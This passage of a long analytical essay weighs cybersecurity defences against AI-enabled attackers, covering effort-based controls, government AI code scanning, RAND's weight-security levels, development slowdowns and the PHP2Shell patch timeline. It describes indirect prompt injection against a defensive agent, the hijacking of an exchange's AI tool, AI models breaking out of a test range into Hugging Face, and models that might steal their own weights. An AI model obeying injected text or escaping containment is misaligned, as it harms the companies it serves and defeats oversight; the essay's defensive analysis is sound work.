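Supporters can reply that configuration mistakes can be fixed. A company can test whether a connection is really blocked, and an AI agent can repeat the test every night. An effort-based control can lose its value even if nobody makes a mistake, because attackers improve. This is a good reason to prefer a barrier that the company can test, but it does not justify trusting one that exists only in a network diagram.

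Another objection is that attackers have budgets and other targets. At the $85 a run that AISI estimated for one of Anthropic's models, an attack that succeeds one time in ten costs $850 on average. A control that cuts the success rate to one in a thousand raises the average cost to $85,000. That may be more than the furniture maker would pay in ransom, and the criminals could spend the same money breaking into a hundred easier companies. But if the price of a run fell tenfold, the attack would cost $8,500, and a foreign intelligence service might have paid the full $85,000. Controls that only make attacks more expensive therefore still protect companies with little to steal, but they protect them less whenever models become cheaper or more skilled.

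Measures that add to an attacker's effort also give defenders more time to detect the attack. If an intruder has a one-in-five chance of triggering an alarm at each machine, a route through five machines has a 67 per cent chance of triggering at least one, and a route through ten has an 89 per cent chance. Splunk's *Why Assume AI Breach is the Next Evolution in Security*, a security vendor's article, recommends aiming such measures at attackers' time and infrastructure, which it considers their scarcest resources, but accepts that the measures help only if defenders respond fast enough.

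Decoy servers are much more useful if they raise an alarm. The Cloud Security Alliance calculates that if a fifth of the servers an attacker finds are decoys, an attacker choosing at random needs 1.25 tries on average to reach a real server, up from 1. That extra work is trivial for an AI agent. But if touching a decoy alerts someone who can disconnect the intruder, the decoy may end the attack. A company reviewing its effort-based controls should check which of them raise an alarm when an attacker works through them, because those that do not will lose their value soonest.

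## The view that defence depends on defenders having equally capable AI

Standard practice and hard barriers are both meant to hold up as attackers' AI improves. Because defenders can use AI too, some researchers and officials conclude that the investments most likely to last are defenders' own AI and access to each new model before attackers get it. On this view, individual controls matter less because defenders can find and repair weaknesses as fast as attackers improve.

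### What defenders start with

Defenders have information and options that attackers lack. A software maker has the complete source code and can search it for bugs before release, when no customer is at risk. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) give the example of a Google AI that found a bug in the database software SQLite that human reviewers had missed. The bug was fixed before the faulty code reached the public.

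A company also knows its own network. The furniture maker could give an AI agent a list of all its machines, accounts and permitted connections, and ask for every route from the office computers to the saws. An intruder has to find those routes from inside the network, and each probe may raise an alarm. Defenders can also share what they find, so one fix for a flaw in common software can protect everybody who installs it.

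Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) believes defenders still hold a structural advantage, and British officials are now trying to use it with AI. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, recommends using AI to harden systems and detect threats. SecurityWeek reports that GCHQ, the NCSC's parent intelligence agency, has drawn up a blueprint for a national defence system that uses AI agents to work at machine speed.

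Buck Shlegeris gave an early statement of the general argument in *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, a Redwood Research essay from June 2024. The essay is about how an AI developer can prevent the theft of its model's parameters, which many people considered extremely hard. Shlegeris replied that by the time the parameters were worth that much trouble, the developer would have a powerful AI to help guard them, which might make security "wildly easier".

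The argument is strongest for AI developers, which have their own best models before anyone else does. A company outside the industry, such as a furniture maker, gets those models later, if at all, and has to find someone who can use them.

### When better AI on both sides helps the defender

Researchers call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offence-defence balance. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that asking how AI will shift this balance is more useful than asking which side it favours now.

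Whether AI progress on both sides helps attackers or defenders may depend on how far AI has already improved. Murphy and Stone describe a 2019 result by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe that further investment by both sides tends to help the attacker when both have invested little and the defender when both have invested heavily. An attacker can use any flaw the defender has missed, so the defender has to find them all. But a system that does not change has a limited number of flaws, so a defender who searches hard enough can eventually remove every one.

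A simple calculation shows both effects. Suppose a program has n serious flaws. The attacker finds each with probability a, and the defender finds and fixes each with probability d. If the two searches are independent, the chance that the attacker ends up with at least one usable flaw is

P = 1 − (1 − a(1 − d))^n

An attacker and an equally capable defender might search independently for the ten flaws in a program. If each side has a 1 per cent chance of finding any given flaw, the attacker has a 9.5 per cent chance of finding at least one that the defender misses. If each side's chance of finding a given flaw is 50 per cent, the attacker's chance of success rises to 94 per cent. If it is 99 per cent, the attacker's chance falls back to 9.5 per cent. Improving AI could therefore make software much less safe before it makes it safer, even if defenders keep up.

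If attackers and defenders use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps whichever side searches first. New features and even repairs can also introduce more flaws. Andrew Lohn, cited by Murphy and Stone, expects AI to leave defenders with more products to protect, and more complex ones.

Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* makes the same argument for the extreme case, in which an ideal defender's system would have no vulnerabilities, so even an ideal attacker could not break in. But it predicts many dramatic AI-enabled incidents in the meantime unless security practice changes substantially. If AI agents could find a serious flaw even in WordPress, most software is probably far from this ideal.

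### Teaching AI agents to hack

A defender with a long list of flaws still has to work out which ones an attacker could use. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that the best way to find out is to build AI agents that attack.

Zhuo and colleagues argue that AI agents change the economics of cyberattacks. A shortage of skilled people used to force criminals to choose between attacking a few valuable targets and making crude attacks on many. AI agents remove the need to choose, and they do not have to be expert hackers, since an attacker who tries thousands of companies can profit from a low success rate. AI developers try to prevent this by filtering training data, teaching models to refuse and blocking suspicious users, but none of these safeguards stops someone who runs an open-weight model and retrains it. Zhuo and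 colleagues conclude that attacks by AI agents are inevitable, and that defenders need similar agents to predict them.

One proposal is to train attacking agents on cyber ranges, where success is easy to measure because an exploit either works or fails. The attacking agents would stay on these ranges, which would be isolated and closely audited. Developers would use records of the attacks to train separate agents that only detect and repair flaws, and would release these defensive agents.

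An agent that breaks into a copy of a company's system shows that a flaw is real and reachable, so the security team doesn't have to investigate it by hand. Zhuo and colleagues accept that such agents are hard to train, because records of complex real attacks are scarce and the agents have to learn specialised tools. They also argue that unreliability may not slow criminals' adoption of AI, since early phishing kits were unreliable too and still made money. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC has reported since September 2026 supports this argument.

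Plans to contain attacking agents in test ranges look weaker since OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face in July. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) call this a human failure of containment and object to saying the models went rogue, because OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and relied on isolation that did not hold. That is a reason to build better ranges rather than abandon them. But if one of the best-funded AI companies could not isolate an attacking agent, an ordinary company should be cautious about running one.

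It is also doubtful that anyone can build an agent that can repair flaws but not exploit them. In *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* (Schneier on Security), the security expert Bruce Schneier compares the problem to medicine, where nobody can teach doctors to treat poisonings without also teaching them how to poison. An agent that locates a flaw and explains how to fix it gives an attacker much of what they need to exploit it.

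### What AI found in British government code

The British government has tried defensive AI in Project Dromos. Two pilot programmes used AI to search 548 code repositories, where developers store source code. Chapman (2026) reports in *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* that the pilots produced 1,352 findings across 18 departments.

In the first pilot described in the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, teams from nine government organisations met weekly for a month and built their own tools around the models. One team passed each repository through six AI agents in turn, each checking and challenging the previous agent's work. In one case, an agent downgraded a finding after confirming that a backup mechanism was in place. Another team ran traditional scanners first, then had the models investigate the results and look for ways to combine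 several small flaws into one attack. People checked the important findings by hand.

The first pilot produced 407 findings. The most serious one described in detail was in an automated process that supported an important government service. An outsider could post a specially worded comment on a proposed code change, and the process would run part of the comment as a command. The attacker could then have stolen the access tokens stored there and used them to tamper with the service's code.

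It is not clear how many of the 1,352 findings mattered. Chapman notes that the government has not published a breakdown by severity or department. The government says it has fixed all the critical ones and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the findings. In the first pilot, other controls already protected against some of the weaknesses. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published in October, reports that the pilots helped find and fix over a thousand "potential" vulnerabilities. The findings were therefore possible weaknesses, some of them very serious, and not all of them gave attackers a way into government systems.

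The models cost little to use in the first pilot, which spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding, excluding staff time. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre found that agents identified possible flaws far faster than people could check them, and that each confirmed flaw still had to go through the ordinary repair process. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses the company's models to find flaws in widely used software, has also found flaws faster than maintainers can repair them.

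The pilot also gave some evidence that defenders do not need the very best model. Many models at or near the frontier did about equally well at scanning code when the teams organised the work properly. The difference between models may be larger for the next step, proving that an attacker could use a flaw. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a July 2026 test on 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. On average, the best closed models exploited 20 of the flaws to run arbitrary code, while the open-weight Kimi K3 did so with none. An organisation might therefore use a cheaper model to look for suspicious code and a stronger one to test what it finds.

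Scanning has not made the government's code safe. In November, *Researcher Finds 100-Plus Flaws in UK Government Code* (Lojo, 2026) reported that a single outside researcher had found more than a hundred serious flaws. The pilots had either missed many of these flaws or not yet searched that code. The government is now spending another £24 million to extend the programme, which Chapman says will concentrate on higher-risk systems.

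### How defensive AI can help an attacker

An AI tool that protects a network also adds to the network's attack surface. Suppose the furniture maker installs an agent that reads security alerts, disconnects infected machines and resets passwords. It has to read text that outsiders can influence, such as file names and failed login attempts. An intruder could name a file so that the agent reads the name as an instruction to reset an administrator's password. This attack, called indirect prompt injection, is more dangerous here than in an ordinary chatbot because the agent has an administrator's powers.

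In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism's account of Binance's investigation, the thieves spent months preparing, used sham job interviews and hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools. In the Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the hijacking was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. Segal says the new element was that the victim had AI, "not that the attacker had AI".

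Any AI tool with access to valuable systems carries the same risk, so the theft does not show that companies should avoid defensive AI. But security tools often need more access than most, so a company that buys one should apply least privilege to it first. For example, the furniture maker could let an agent read alerts and recommend actions, but have a separate program that accepts only a few fixed requests reset passwords. An injected instruction could then mislead the agent but not make it change a password.

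AI agents that write or repair code face a related danger. Woodward and Rogoyski describe attackers who plant malicious code in public repositories, from which the agents copy it into other programs. The effects may take weeks or months to appear.

The first British pilot avoided much of this risk. It searched code that was already public, so sharing that code with a model's developer revealed no secrets, and a person reviewed anything important. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre planned to include private code in the next phase, which could uncover flaws in more sensitive systems but would also mean trusting more people and tools with code that attackers have not seen.

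### How long early access lasts

Developers of the best models sometimes give defenders a head start. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* describes Project Glasswing as Anthropic's effort, with leading technology companies and security agencies, to prepare the industry for models like Mythos Preview. The UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (April 2026) mentions OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

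A head start helps defenders only if they fix flaws before it ends. By AISI's figures, open-weight models catch up in about half a year, and anyone can then search for the remaining flaws with a comparable model and no safeguards. Schneier likewise expects restrictions on the large companies' models to give defenders "a few months at best". If a software maker uses early access to find 1,000 flaws but fixes only 300 in that time, the other 700 are still there for attackers to find.

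Access can also end without warning. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered a leading AI developer to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access and had no remedy under their contracts. According to the UK Defence Journal, British ministers regard the concentration of advanced AI in a few foreign countries as a strategic risk.

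Few countries can respond by building their own advanced models. The cost of training the most advanced models has been rising by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year, and the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiating guarantees of access, running models on domestic computers and keeping open-weight models as a fallback. Because basic failings still account for most successful intrusions, they also recommend continued work on basic security, and they consider dependence on foreign models a growing danger rather than an immediate one.

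The open models that defenders could fall back on if they lost access to closed ones have become much better. In July, Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. By November, its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on newer cyber ranges. A defender without closed models could therefore use AI as good as most criminals can run for themselves, but would still be about half a year behind a government that builds the best models or can demand access to them.

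### Organisations that adopt technology late

Even guaranteed access to capable AI does little for an organisation without staff to use it. Murphy and Stone call such organisations "trailing-edge", meaning that they run old software, have few security staff and install patches slowly. They cite British government figures showing that 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40 per cent used two-factor authentication and 19 per cent had trained staff in cyber security in the past year. A company without a written policy may still patch promptly, but most of these businesses do not appear ready to manage a team of AI agents.

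Murphy and Stone argue that spending so little was often a reasonable gamble. There were more vulnerable companies than skilled criminals, so most companies could expect to be left alone. Cheap AI attacks end that protection. AI also lets attackers produce exploits sooner, so a company that reaches the standard of today's best defenders may still be too slow. Murphy and Stone expect many companies to invest more only after an attack has cost them a great deal.

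Late adopters get some benefit from other people's AI. If Google uses AI to find and fix a flaw in a service it hosts, a furniture maker that uses the service is safer without doing anything. But many companies also depend on software that no supplier will scan or patch, because they wrote it themselves or changed it to suit their needs. The furniture maker might, for example, rely on a twenty-year-old program that sends orders to its saws.

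Repair matters as much as discovery in the earlier calculation. Suppose the attacker and the defender can each find 99 per cent of a program's ten flaws. If the defender fixes only half of the flaws it finds, instead of all of them, the attacker's chance of holding a usable flaw rises from 9.5 per cent to 99.9 per cent, so having AI as good as the attacker's makes almost no difference.

### Keeping pace with each new model

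Defensive AI will carry over only if defenders keep pace with attackers at each new generation of models. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and for each flaw, independently, a company using AI has a 90 per cent chance of fixing it and attackers have a 10 per cent chance of finding it. The chance that attackers find at least one unfixed flaw is then about 10 per cent. If attackers move to a model that finds each flaw with 99 per cent probability and the company stays with its old one, the chance rises to 65 per cent. If the company instead gets the new model first and has a 99.9 per cent chance of fixing each flaw before attackers begin to search, the chance is 1 per cent.

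A single scan, or a licence for one model, therefore loses value quickly, but the instructions and records used with the model may stay useful for longer. In the first British pilot, one department turned an audit of hundreds of services into five sets of instructions for an AI model, which its staff can apply to any repository. A company that keeps such instructions, an accurate map of its network and a record of past findings can repeat the whole search when a better model appears, or change suppliers if it loses access to one.

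A company whose AI models found more flaws would still need to repair them faster. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre warns that badly planned searches waste tokens on unimportant code and leave overstretched staff to sort through the results. An organisation that can fix only ten flaws a week would do better to start with the systems outsiders can reach and expand the search as it becomes able to fix more.

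## The view that today's controls cannot be relied on against much more capable AI

A company that keeps up with new models can at least test its network with AI about as good as the attacker's. Some AI safety researchers are more concerned about an attacker that is better than every person and model that has tested the network. They think a control's success against people or current models is weak evidence of how it would perform against such an attacker. They therefore want AI developers and governments to delay the arrival of AI this capable and limit who can use it.

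### Origins of the argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Goertzel (2026) writes in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that the book gathered arguments Eliezer Yudkowsky and others had been making for years. Yudkowsky restated his position in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares. Goertzel, an AI researcher, considers that book's thesis extremely incorrect. Both books are mainly about AI that escapes human control, but much of the reasoning also applies to AI that people use as a weapon.

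One of Bostrom's examples shows why he distrusted lists of what a system can and cannot do. Researchers had a search program design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without the capacitor that such circuits normally need. The program's design looked unworkable, but it worked because the tracks of the circuit board acted as an aerial and picked up signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. Withholding the capacitor as a security measure would have seemed safe, but it would have failed. The program found its design without special insight, by trying a great many, including some that no engineer would have considered.

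### Why passing a test is weak evidence

The argument starts from the fact that security testers can only try attacks they know or can invent. If the furniture maker's testers launch 300 attacks and all fail, the company can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one attack in a hundred would succeed, because with a success rate of 1 per cent, the chance of 300 failures in a row is 0.99^300, or about 4.9 per cent. But this calculation treats the 300 attacks as a random sample of what an intruder would try, so the result applies only to intruders with a repertoire similar to the testers'.

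A more capable attacker can recognise more ways into a network. Suppose a network has twenty ways in and human testers can recognise twelve. The company closes those twelve and the next test finds nothing, but an attacker who can also recognise three of the other eight still gets in. The test would have given the same result if the network had only ever had twelve ways in.

Generous, Cook and Pruet, who work at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, write about national defence as a whole in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025). They argue that for decades a country could judge what its rivals might invent from what its own scientists could do, because everyone had the same science and the same shortage of talented people. AI may have ended that, and no theory predicts what 100,000 AI agents working together on a supercomputer would find.

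Their example is the search for a faster way to factor large numbers, which would break some common encryption. They estimate that half a dozen mathematicians might produce one promising idea a year, for perhaps a million dollars. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars. Nearly all would be worthless, but checking them costs little and the attacker needs only one to work.

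Defenders also have trouble estimating how many flaws they have missed. A standard method compares independent searches by two teams. If each team finds 20 flaws and 10 appear on both lists, each has found about half of the total. The total is then about 40, and since the teams have found 30 between them, about 10 remain. However, this estimate leaves out any kind of flaw that neither team can recognise.

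Experience with human attackers supports this step. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) assumes that some attack methods are unknown to security experts. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that most of the attacks they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public. Anyone who judges such attackers by published cases will therefore underestimate them.

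The argument shows that evidence is missing, not that the controls will fail. Its strength also depends on how far the attacker's model is ahead of the tester's. A company avoids much of the problem if it tests its network with a model of the same generation as the attacker's. Generous and colleagues similarly recommend that the United States run a large programme to find out what AI can do by trying it. The argument is much stronger for equipment that has to last ten years, because nobody can test it now against the models of 2036. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, reach a related conclusion about the models themselves, that tests before release may be a weaker basis for policy than many current frameworks assume.

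This argument gives the furniture maker another reason to prefer hard barriers, whose assumptions it can check, to a control such as an email filter. The main evidence for the filter is its record against past messages, and the argument undermines that kind of evidence.

### RAND's five levels for protecting model weights

AI safety researchers give high priority to protecting the parameters of closed models, also called weights, from theft. In its report, RAND proposed five security levels for preventing such theft, each defined by the kind of attacker the system should stop.

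To decide what each level requires, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 methods of attack, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. The experts then estimated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. Eight of the methods were probably infeasible for criminals but feasible for the more capable states.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of what the level adds |
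|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Multi-factor authentication, regular patching, backups |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, hardware keys for sensitive actions, outside reviews |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and malicious employees | Very few people with access to the weights, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
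| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND words its claims more cautiously for the highest security level. It says that systems at the first four levels "can likely" stop their attackers, but that a system at level 5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of its attackers. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. If experts disagree this much about human attackers with large budgets, they have even less basis for confidence about a more capable attacker.

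In 2024 RAND wrote that level 5 was not yet possible, and the leading developers are still well short of it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, cites a December *Financial Times* report in which two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3.

Others have since developed the framework. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote a first draft of detailed requirements for level 5, with help from security staff at several AI developers. They want developers to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) adapted the five levels to the research ideas behind a model and identified 44 methods of attack.

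None of these versions adds a sixth level. The attacker in Thiergart and colleagues' draft is comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years on the task with up to $1 billion and the help of a state. The draft also mentions AI models that might try to steal their own weights, but leaves measures specific to them for later. An attacker could instead spend the $1 billion on running AI models. At the $85 that AISI estimated for a long run with one of Anthropic's models, it would pay for nearly 12 million runs. Those runs would not amount to 1,000 such experts, but nobody has tested a data centre against an attack that uses AI on that scale.

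One can doubt that today's controls will hold against much more capable AI and still ask AI developers to install more of them. The people who might steal model weights this year are criminals and states using today's models, and defenders know a good deal about these attackers. Stopping them limits who will have the next model and the one after that.

The delay gained by preventing a model's theft depends on what the thief wants. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones on cyber tasks by about half a year, so prevention probably delays criminals' access to similar abilities by about that long. A state might gain more from theft, because it could use the model to speed up its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues' main case for level 5 is a developer close to automating that research completely. Such a developer would be protecting much more than a commercial product. *Eight Ways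 the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the US government should treat the companies' security as its own responsibility.

### Limiting what released models can do

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can try to make the model less useful for cyberattacks. Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material related to cyberattacks from its training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the released version solved 81 per cent of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained with the material. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 per cent.

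The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but took away only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. An attacker willing to use another company's model loses even less, because DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which is also open, scored 85.7 per cent on the same test.

Filtering might achieve more if a developer did it from the start of training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with a great deal of further training, so the filter presumably did not affect what K3 had already learned. Even then, anyone who has the weights can retrain the model on the missing material.

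A developer that keeps its weights private can also delay a model's release. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The pause protects other companies from misuse of those models, but only until somebody publishes the weights of a comparable model.

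### What slowing development buys

Amodei (2026) also argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Downes (2026), in a commentary also called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says the Hugging Face break-in prompted the essay. He quotes Amodei's worry that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of AI agents could take over the entire internet.

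In November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effect for the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress. In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can presumably start the later run with better methods and recover most of the lost time.

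A waiting period between finishing a model and using it for AI research has a larger effect, because it applies to each new model. Anthropic is trying a period of 14 days. Lifland expects that keeping to this throughout the coming period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei has proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months, on the generous assumption that the requirement starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

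These are medians of very wide ranges, and they come from a group that wants a much longer slowdown. The waiting-period estimates are also for research and office work, so attack skills could be delayed by more or less. But the measures differ enough to matter, and a company that continues its research during a training delay does not slow down much.

Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter, so he thinks an international agreement will probably be necessary. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI developers more open and spreading power among more companies and countries. Anthropic has argued, in a statement Downes quotes second-hand, that a pause by a single company would mostly "change who the front-runner is". For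 a company worried about hackers, a slowdown by several developers has the same weakness if another developer continues and publishes its model's weights.

### Limits that hold for any attacker

Some hard barriers rest on physical limits. Thiergart and colleagues would keep a model's weights in an enclosure whose hardware limits how fast data can leave, even if other security measures fail. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, or about 3 terabytes at one byte each. Copying them out at 100 kilobits a second would take more than seven years. An attacker who had taken over every computer in the enclosure could compress the file, but copying it would still take nearly two years if it were a quarter of the size.

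RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) applies similar ideas to an entire data centre for running trained models. Some of the centre's links would carry data in only one direction, and engineers would prove mathematically that critical components work as designed. RAND believes developers could build such a centre today with proven technology, though it had judged level 5 impossible two years earlier. Because the centre would have few connections and fixed software, RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use.

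These examples show that some controls remain useful against a superior attacker, but each guards against only some threats. The slow line that would take years to transmit the weights could carry ten kilobytes of research code in under a second, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a few lines of code or a brief conversation can reveal an important idea. Limiting the line's speed also doesn't stop a technician from walking out with a disk.

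Mathematical limits, too, hold only under certain conditions. A long encryption key, like a long random password, protects against guessing but not against an attacker who finds a previously unknown shortcut, which is what the AI agents in Generous and colleagues' factoring example would be looking for.

### Whether weaker attackers arrive first

Critics can also reply that AI will become moderately dangerous before it becomes extremely dangerous. Defenders would face weaker versions of an attack first and could repair the flaws those exposed. Events in 2026 fit this pattern fairly well. The AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC has seen since September were noisy and used old weaknesses, which gave organisations a warning and something specific to fix. The Hugging Face break-in led Amodei to call for slower development before anything worse had happened.

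This helps only if the stronger attacker arrives long enough after the weaker one. On Moonshot's test, its open model K3 scored 33.3 per cent and its successor, K3.1 Pro, also open, scored 81 per cent. AISI had tested K3 by July and K3.1 Pro came out in October, so defenders had about three months between the two.

The interval between moderately capable attackers and much more capable ones could become much shorter. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within 2 to 10 years AI will begin to improve itself in a loop, and that the resulting models will prove wrong any calculation of what AI cannot possibly do. The group argues against researchers who see AI as a normal technology and expect it to advance much more slowly. If the AI Futures Project is right, moderately capable attackers would still come first, but the interval would perhaps last only weeks.

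Weaker attackers also expose only the weaknesses they can use. In the example with twenty ways into a network, an attacker who can recognise only twelve will never reveal the other eight, however long the company has to prepare.

### Whether defenders use the time

A delay, like early access to a model, helps only if defenders use it, and those who want more time generally accept this. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. OpenAI wants defenders to find and fix weaknesses before attack capabilities become widely available. An open letter from August 2026 makes a similar appeal and had more than 100 signatories, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*.

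The estimated delays are short compared with the time repairs take. The Cloud Security Alliance estimates that a company with its own data centre takes about 60 days to deploy a fix. A delay of two or three days would cover at most a twentieth of that. The two months that Lifland expects from a longer waiting period would give the company time for one round of fixes, if it started at once.

Some of the most important measures take much longer. Thiergart and colleagues limited their first draft to requirements that developers have to plan years ahead, such as secure buildings and AI chips with new security features. A developer that has already ordered these could use an extra five months to finish and test the work, but one that has not might only have time to choose a site.

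## Patching: whether repair can keep pace with discovery

A company can install a patch in minutes, whereas a secure data centre takes years to build. The NCSC now wants internet-facing systems patched within hours, but fast installation only helps once somebody has found the flaw and released a fix. AI has made finding flaws much faster, while writing, testing and installing fixes still depend largely on people.

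### Twelve days to find, ten weeks to fix

A recent case shows which parts of patching take the most time. PHP is a free programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider without a login run commands on a web server.

PHP limits how much memory each request may use. If a request reached the limit at the wrong moment, PHP stopped and left half-built data behind, which it later treated as complete. An attacker who timed this carefully could take over the web server program. The other flaw was similar in that PHP could go on using memory that belonged to an earlier request after a fatal error.

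According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer saw the first signs of the memory-limit problem in 2024, while fixing something else. Nobody knew how to exploit it. Every fix the security team considered had a drawback, such as breaking existing websites or requiring changes to many add-ons that other people maintain. The team decided by consensus and could not agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months, a delay the Foundation calls "a structural failure".

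On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began an AI-assisted audit of PHP under an OpenAI programme. Twelve days later it reported a working attack, and on the same day OpenAI independently reported the flaw behind it. Two teams had found this old flaw at about the same time, so attackers with similar models might have found it too.

The repair took another 71 days. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) gives the later dates.

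| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the start of the audit to a working attack | 30 July to 11 August | 12 |
| From the first reports to a formal advisory | 11 to 27 August | 16 |
| From the advisory to a proposed fix | 27 August to 25 September | 29 |
| From the proposed fix to the final version | 25 September to 18 October | 23 |
| From the final version to release | 18 to 21 October | 3 |

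The fix was slow partly because code throughout PHP relied on the old behaviour, so 390 files had to change. The Foundation had several people working on it full time, and eventually around the clock. AI helps the security team check reports and group those with the same cause, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch. A model could perhaps have drafted the changes faster, but someone would still have had to decide which websites and add-ons it was acceptable to break, and that question had held up the work since 2024.

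AI has also given the team more reports to read. The PHP Foundation reports that between 1 July and mid-October the team published 15 flaws and dealt with over 100 other reports that were duplicates, described no real flaw or could not be reproduced. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that a team member reads each report and tries to reproduce it before the team gives a verdict.

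After a patch is released, everyone who runs the software still has to install it. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the new version and how to tell that it had installed. An AI agent with access to a company's machines could answer these questions quickly. Testing is harder to shorten, because a company that wants to see how a patch behaves during a normal working day has to run it for a day.

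### How a patch reveals the flaw it repairs

An attacker who missed a flaw can often learn about it from the patch. Comparing the old and new versions of a program shows which lines the developers changed, and the change suggests what was wrong. Anyone can make this comparison for open-source software like PHP. If the source code is not public, specialists must first translate the program back into a readable form.

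Daubois published one such comparison for PHP. In the old version, when code tried to exceed the memory limit, the function that allocates memory jumped straight out of that code. In the new version, the function records an error, allocates the memory anyway and lets the code finish. PHP then stops the request at the next safe point. A reader can infer that the jump was dangerous because it left work unfinished. The attacker still has to make PHP run out of memory at a useful moment, which takes more skill than reading the change.

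Finding a flaw by comparing code before and after a patch used to need an expert with time to spare. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026) warns that each patch now becomes "an exploit blueprint", because AI speeds up both the comparison and the writing of the exploit. It describes a website where users submit an entry from the CVE catalogue, the public list of known flaws, and publicly available models write an exploit automatically. Similarly, in Anthropic's tests on Linux, a model turned flaws that already had patches into a working attack in under a day.

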